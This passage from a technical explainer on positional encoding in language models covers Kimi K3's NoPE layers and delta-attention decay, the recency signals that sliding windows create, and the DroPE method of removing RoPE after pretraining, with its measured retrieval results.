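| Kimi Linear | 7 global layers | 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention |
| Kimi K3 | 24 global layers | 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, also without RoPE |

The local layers save memory, because a global layer has to store a key and a value for every earlier token, even if it compresses them. *Kimi K3*, by the developers of SGLang, a program for running large models, estimates that a million-token request takes about 27 gigabytes on each graphics processor with K3's 24 global layers, and would take about 105 if all 93 layers were global.

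Developers drop RoPE from the global layers mostly to handle longer texts. On texts longer than those in training, RoPE turns its slow pairs by angles that did not occur in training, and developers have to adjust the rotation speeds. A NoPE layer needs no such adjustment. Raschka, who writes guides to model architectures, reports that the developers of Kimi Linear, K3's much smaller predecessor, gave this reason and also said that the global layers run more efficiently without RoPE.

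### Kimi K3 has no encoding but plenty of recency

According to SGLang, none of the layers in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses RoPE. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it the first frontier-level model he knows of with NoPE in every layer. It differs from the NoPE models in the earlier comparisons in more than size, because Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) itself favors recent tokens.

A KDA head stores no separate key and value for each token. It keeps a single matrix $S$ of fixed size and updates it at every token $t$:

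$$S_t = (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

Here $k_t$ is the token's key, scaled to length 1, and $v_t$ is its value. The vector $\alpha_t$ has one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the key, and these numbers shrink the old contents of the matrix. The number $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the new value replaces whatever the matrix held for that key. The head reads from the matrix by multiplying it by a query.

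Suppose two neighbouring tokens have the same key but different values, $v_1$ and then $v_2$, and for simplicity let $\alpha$ be one number and $\beta$ the same at both tokens. Reading with that key gives

$$\beta\, v_2 + (1-\beta)\,\alpha\,\beta\, v_1,$$

so the later value always counts for more. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the later value has a weight of 0.5 and the earlier one 0.225. The shrinking also accumulates with distance. If $\alpha$ stayed at $e^{-m}$ throughout, anything written $d$ tokens ago would have shrunk by $e^{-md}$, which is the factor ALiBi applies to its attention weights before they are normalized.

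According to SGLang, K3 doesn't use RoPE because this accumulated decay carries information about order and distance. Unlike ALiBi's slope, the decay depends on the text. An $\alpha$ close to 1 preserves old information over long distances, while the strongest forgetting K3 permits in one step leaves just under 1% of it. About three quarters of K3's layers therefore favour recent tokens by construction, so classifying K3 as "no encoding" in a comparison would be misleading about the source of any recency bias.

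In November 2026, Moonshot AI replaced the 24 global layers in an updated version, K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka, a learned component now selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query to attend to. Unlike a sliding window, this selection can include tokens from anywhere in the text.

### How a sliding window marks distance

Dawes and colleagues try to explain how the global NoPE layers in such models get positional information. They mainly study sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the last $w$ tokens, itself included. This is equivalent to adding a positional term that is zero inside the window and minus infinity outside it. The term never decreases from earlier to later tokens, so the window shifts the local layer's attention weight toward later ones, as in the single-row proof. The window's effect on the next layer is less obvious.

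Assume, as is roughly true before training, that the local layer gives equal weight to every token in the window and that the value vectors are unrelated and of similar length. Each output is then an average of $w$ values. With a window of 64, the outputs at neighbouring positions have 63 values in common, and those two positions apart have 62. At distance $d$, the shared fraction is also the cosine similarity:

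$$\cos(y_i, y_{i-d}) = 1 - \frac{d}{w} \quad \text{for } d < w, \qquad \text{and } 0 \text{ for } d \ge w.$$

The formula does not depend on the position $i$, so the similarity is the same throughout a long text once the first window is full. But in an all-global NoPE layer, the similarities cluster near 1 as the text grows.

| Layer | 1 token back | 10 back | 100 back | 1,000 back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
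| Window of 128 | 0.992 | 0.922 | 0.219 | 0 |
| Window of 512 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Window of 4,096 | 0.9998 | 0.9976 | 0.976 | 0.756 |
| All-global, query at position 8,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9994 | 0.994 | 0.935 |

Over short distances, a window of width $w$ separates tokens about as well as an all-global layer does at position $w/2$. A later head has to magnify the similarities $w/2$ times to produce the score gap that ALiBi's steepest head creates between the tokens one and ten places back. With a window of 128, this factor is 64 at any point in the text, compared with about 8,000 for the all-global layer at position 8,000.

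A narrow window gives no distance signal past its edge, so in a single layer with a window of 128, tokens 200 and 2,000 places back look equally far away. Stacking layers widens the reach. If twelve such layers followed one another with nothing in between, the similarity would fall off roughly as a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 180 tokens. That is still short compared with a text of 8,000 tokens, and beyond several hundred tokens this mechanism gives almost no information about distance.

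The same reasoning applies to KDA. If each step multiplies older contributions by a fixed factor $\lambda < 1$, outputs $d$ places apart have a similarity of about $\lambda^d$, wherever they are in the sequence.

An earlier result about SWAN-GPT is consistent with this. Dawes and colleagues report that Puvvada and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict a token's absolute position from its vector. The probes succeeded on models with only global NoPE layers and failed on hybrids with sliding windows. A full window averages over the same number of tokens at every position, so its output contains little information about absolute position, but the similarity between two outputs still reflects the distance between them.

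### From similar vectors to higher scores

The signal passes through several other operations before it reaches a global layer's scores. The residual connection adds the window's output to the earlier vector, which dilutes the similarity between neighbours if their earlier vectors were unrelated. Normalizing vectors to a standard length doesn't change their cosine similarities, but the learned rescaling of each coordinate that usually accompanies it can.

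Dawes and colleagues show how the rescaling can help. Vectors at all positions tend to share a component, which makes even distant tokens look somewhat alike. If this component accounts for half of each vector's squared length, and the remaining parts have a similarity of 0.9 for neighbours and 0 for distant tokens, the overall similarities are 0.95 and 0.5. If the rescaling halves the shared component's length, they become 0.92 and 0.2, which widens the gap from 0.45 to 0.72.

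For a wide feed-forward network with random weights, Dawes and colleagues use a known formula that relates the similarity $p$ of two inputs to the similarity of the two outputs:

$$k(p) = \frac{\sum_n a_n^2\, p^n}{\sum_n a_n^2},$$

where the $a_n$ depend on the network's nonlinearity. All the coefficients are positive or zero, so for similarities above zero a more similar pair of inputs never becomes the less similar pair of outputs. The gaps can shrink, however. With the common ReLU nonlinearity, similarities of 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0.32, 0.61 and 1. Training can change the network's weights in ways that break this guarantee, as in the NoPE model in which Kim and colleagues found that the feed-forward network reversed the pattern.

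Dawes and colleagues measured how each operation in a trained model with a window of 128 tokens changed the gap between the similarity of neighbouring tokens and that of tokens 4,096 places apart. The sliding-window layers widened this gap the most. The global NoPE layers widened it much less, and normalization also widened it. The residual additions and feed-forward networks narrowed it. Over a whole block, the changes mostly offset one another.

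In the last step, the global layer's query and key matrices read out the similarity. They have to learn to do this, so recency bias in the global layers' attention scores should appear only with training.

### Trained hybrids with windows from 64 to 4,096 tokens

To test this, Dawes and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on 12 billion tokens and 350-million-parameter models on 24 billion. Global NoPE layers alternated with sliding-window layers, whose windows ranged from 64 to 4,096 tokens in powers of two. The window layers used RoPE in one set of models and no encoding in another. They then ran textbook chapters of 8,192 tokens through the models and averaged similarities and scores at each distance up to 4,096, using only queries from the second half of each text, where all those distances were available.

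Before training, the scores in the global layers depended only weakly on distance. A preference for recent tokens emerged early in training and then stabilized. It was weakest in the first global layers, rose over the next few and stayed about level through the rest of the network, even though the similarity between neighbouring vectors kept growing with depth. Models that used KDA instead of sliding windows showed the same general pattern. These scores are averages over heads and texts, so the attention weights can't be calculated from them.

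Some of this recency could come from the text itself, since neighbouring words are related. When the researchers replaced the chapters with randomly chosen tokens, the recency in the vectors persisted. It also appeared in the scores in the global layers, most clearly with small windows, though less consistently than on real text. Like the shuffled story in Rahimi and colleagues' test, this control rules out the input text as the only cause, but not the training data.

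With RoPE in the window layers, smaller windows gave a stronger similarity signal but barely changed the recency in the global layers' scores. Dawes and colleagues suggest that training settles on a fairly constant score bias and adjusts the query and key matrices to reach it. Smaller windows also lowered validation loss, despite using less computation. The researchers think the stronger signal may be part of the reason, but the comparison doesn't separate it from the other effects of a narrower window.

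The models with no encoding in either kind of layer are the better test of the mechanism, because none of their recency can come from RoPE. Window size mattered much more in these models. With small windows, the global layers developed score recency and the models trained well. With large windows, the average score gap between near and distant tokens was strongly positive in some layers and strongly negative in others, and the models failed to learn language effectively.

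Dawes and colleagues attribute the failure to the weak distance signal from wide windows. That may be right, but all-global NoPE models have an even weaker signal late in a text, and those that Haviv and colleagues trained, at up to 1.3 billion parameters, did only slightly worse than models with encodings. However, those models worked on shorter texts and could infer absolute position from the growing number of tokens in each average, which a window layer hides. Unstable training is another possible cause, given how large the scores in the failed models became.

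The small-window models are the most relevant to the comparison with "no encoding". They have no positional encoding, yet the attention scores in their global layers favour recent tokens. This bias comes from the neighbouring local layers, where the window acts as a crude encoding. So whether a layer uses RoPE or ALiBi is a poor predictor of whether its attention favours recent tokens.

### Pretraining with an encoding and then removing it

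In a method called DroPE, Gelberg and colleagues pretrain a model with RoPE, remove the rotation from every layer, and continue training briefly at the original text length. They argue that an encoding helps a model learn positional patterns early in training but later hinders it on texts longer than those it trained on.

To measure positional patterns, they choose a weight $c_{ij}$ for every query and key position, with the weights in each row adding up to zero, and define the positional bias of a head as

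$$A^c = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij}\, A_{ij},$$

where $T$ is the length of the text. Even attention gives zero for any choice of $c$. Setting $c_{ij}$ to 1 for the query's own token and to $-1/(i-1)$ for each earlier one measures how strongly each token attends to itself. The choice $c_{ij} = j - (i+1)/2$ would measure recency, as the distance by which the average attended position lies past the middle of the visible text. The five-token ALiBi row with slope $\ln 2$ would score about 1.2. The measure covers any positional preference, including one for the first token, so a high value is not necessarily a sign of recency.

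#### Why NoPE models learn positional patterns slowly

In a NoPE head, scores within a row can differ only if the keys differ. Gelberg and colleagues define the spread $\Delta$ of a layer's vectors as the largest distance between a token's vector and the average of the vectors up to some later position. They prove that no score differs from its row's average by more than $B^2\sqrt{H}\,\Delta$, where $H$ is the number of heads and $B$ is a limit on the size of the weight matrices. Softmax turns small differences in scores into equally small differences in weights. For example, if every score lies within 0.1 of the average, the weights differ from an even distribution by at most 0.1 in total, so at most 5% of the attention has moved.

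When attention is nearly even, it takes nearly the same average at every position, so it can't spread the vectors apart, and the next layer also starts with vectors that are close together. The gradients of $A^c$ with respect to the query and key matrices are small for the same reason. In this sense, NoPE models develop positional bias at a bounded rate.

Layer normalization makes the theorem less informative than it looks. It rescales the short embeddings of an untrained model to a standard length, which magnifies the differences between them. The theorem's constants include this effect, so they may be large. Gelberg and colleagues measured far smaller gradients at initialization with NoPE than with RoPE, which is better evidence than the theorem.

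RoPE avoids the problem because its scores differ between positions even when the tokens don't. For a text that repeats one word, Gelberg and colleagues take $c_{ij}$ to be the head's own attention weight minus $1/i$. The positional bias then equals the average over rows of

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^2 - \frac{1}{i},$$

which is positive unless every row is even. They prove that the rotation makes at least one row uneven in a sufficiently long text, and that the gradient isn't zero either. A RoPE model therefore has a positional pattern to strengthen or weaken from the first step, though it need not be a preference for recent tokens.

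The gradient bounds apply only at the start of training. They explain why positional patterns are delayed in a NoPE model, but the model may still end up with strong ones. Score recency appeared early in Dawes and colleagues' hybrids, which had RoPE or a small window in the layers next to the NoPE layers.

#### What happens after removal

Gelberg and colleagues trained models with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text. The model without positional encodings (NoPE) had higher perplexity than the RoPE model throughout training. For DroPE, they took the RoPE model after 14 billion tokens, removed RoPE and retrained the model on the remaining 2 billion tokens. Its final perplexity was about the same as that of the model trained with RoPE throughout, and lower than that of the NoPE model.

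DroPE and NoPE end with the same architecture and have read the same amount of text, so the difference between them comes from training history. Barbero and colleagues proved that a single NoPE head can't attend to just the previous token, so removing the rotation should disable the heads that used the fast-rotating pairs to do so. Two billion tokens of training after the removal were evidently enough for the network to compensate. Models without an encoding are therefore not all equivalent as baselines. A recency pattern that RoPE helped to establish could survive in some other form after the rotation is gone, and measuring perplexity wouldn't show whether it had.

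The researchers then tested retrieval on texts twice as long as those in training. The model had to find values hidden in the text, which were the values for several keys at once, the value for one key among many, or all the values for one key. Each figure is the success rate in percent over 500 trials.

| Model | Several keys | One key among many | All values of one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
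| RoPE, rescaled (NTK) | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE, rescaled (YaRN) | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE throughout | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Yang and colleagues' hybrid with sliding windows | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

ALiBi's scores are what one would expect from a penalty that grows with distance, because a distant matching token needs a much higher content score than nearby tokens to overcome it. NoPE did much better than ALiBi on the two tasks that involve a single key. DroPE's lead over NoPE on those tasks is small and could be due to chance, but on the task with several keys DroPE succeeded three times as often as NoPE.

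The two rescaled versions slow RoPE's rotation so that the angles on a longer text stay within the range seen in training. YaRN leaves the fast pairs almost unchanged and slows the slowest by the same factor as the text has grown. In a small pretrained Qwen model, Gelberg and colleagues found that a head with a fixed positional pattern behaved much as before under this change, while a head that matched content shifted its attention among the tokens around the answer it had to find. They also found that both YaRN and cutting off everything beyond the training length kept perplexity steady on longer texts but failed to retrieve facts from far back. A model can therefore keep perplexity steady on long texts while using only the recent part of them.

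DroPE also worked on models that others had pretrained. For a SmolLM model with 360 million parameters, pretrained on 600 billion tokens, training on fewer than 5 billion more tokens restored over 95% of its performance on standard benchmarks. On a set of long-text tasks, its average score was 30.5, against 19.9 for YaRN and 3.0 for the unchanged model. This comparison favours DroPE somewhat, because the researchers also normalized queries and keys to keep training stable, and the recalibrated model was trained on more text than the others. DroPE still scored lower than one rescaled version of RoPE on summarizing government reports.

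Recalibration took 20 billion tokens for each of two larger models, which is 2% of the original training for SmolLM-1.7B and 0.5% for Llama 2 7B. The recalibrated SmolLM-1.7B had an average long-text score of 21.5, compared with 18.5 for the best rescaled RoPE. For Llama 2 7B, the scores were 26.1 and 21.9.
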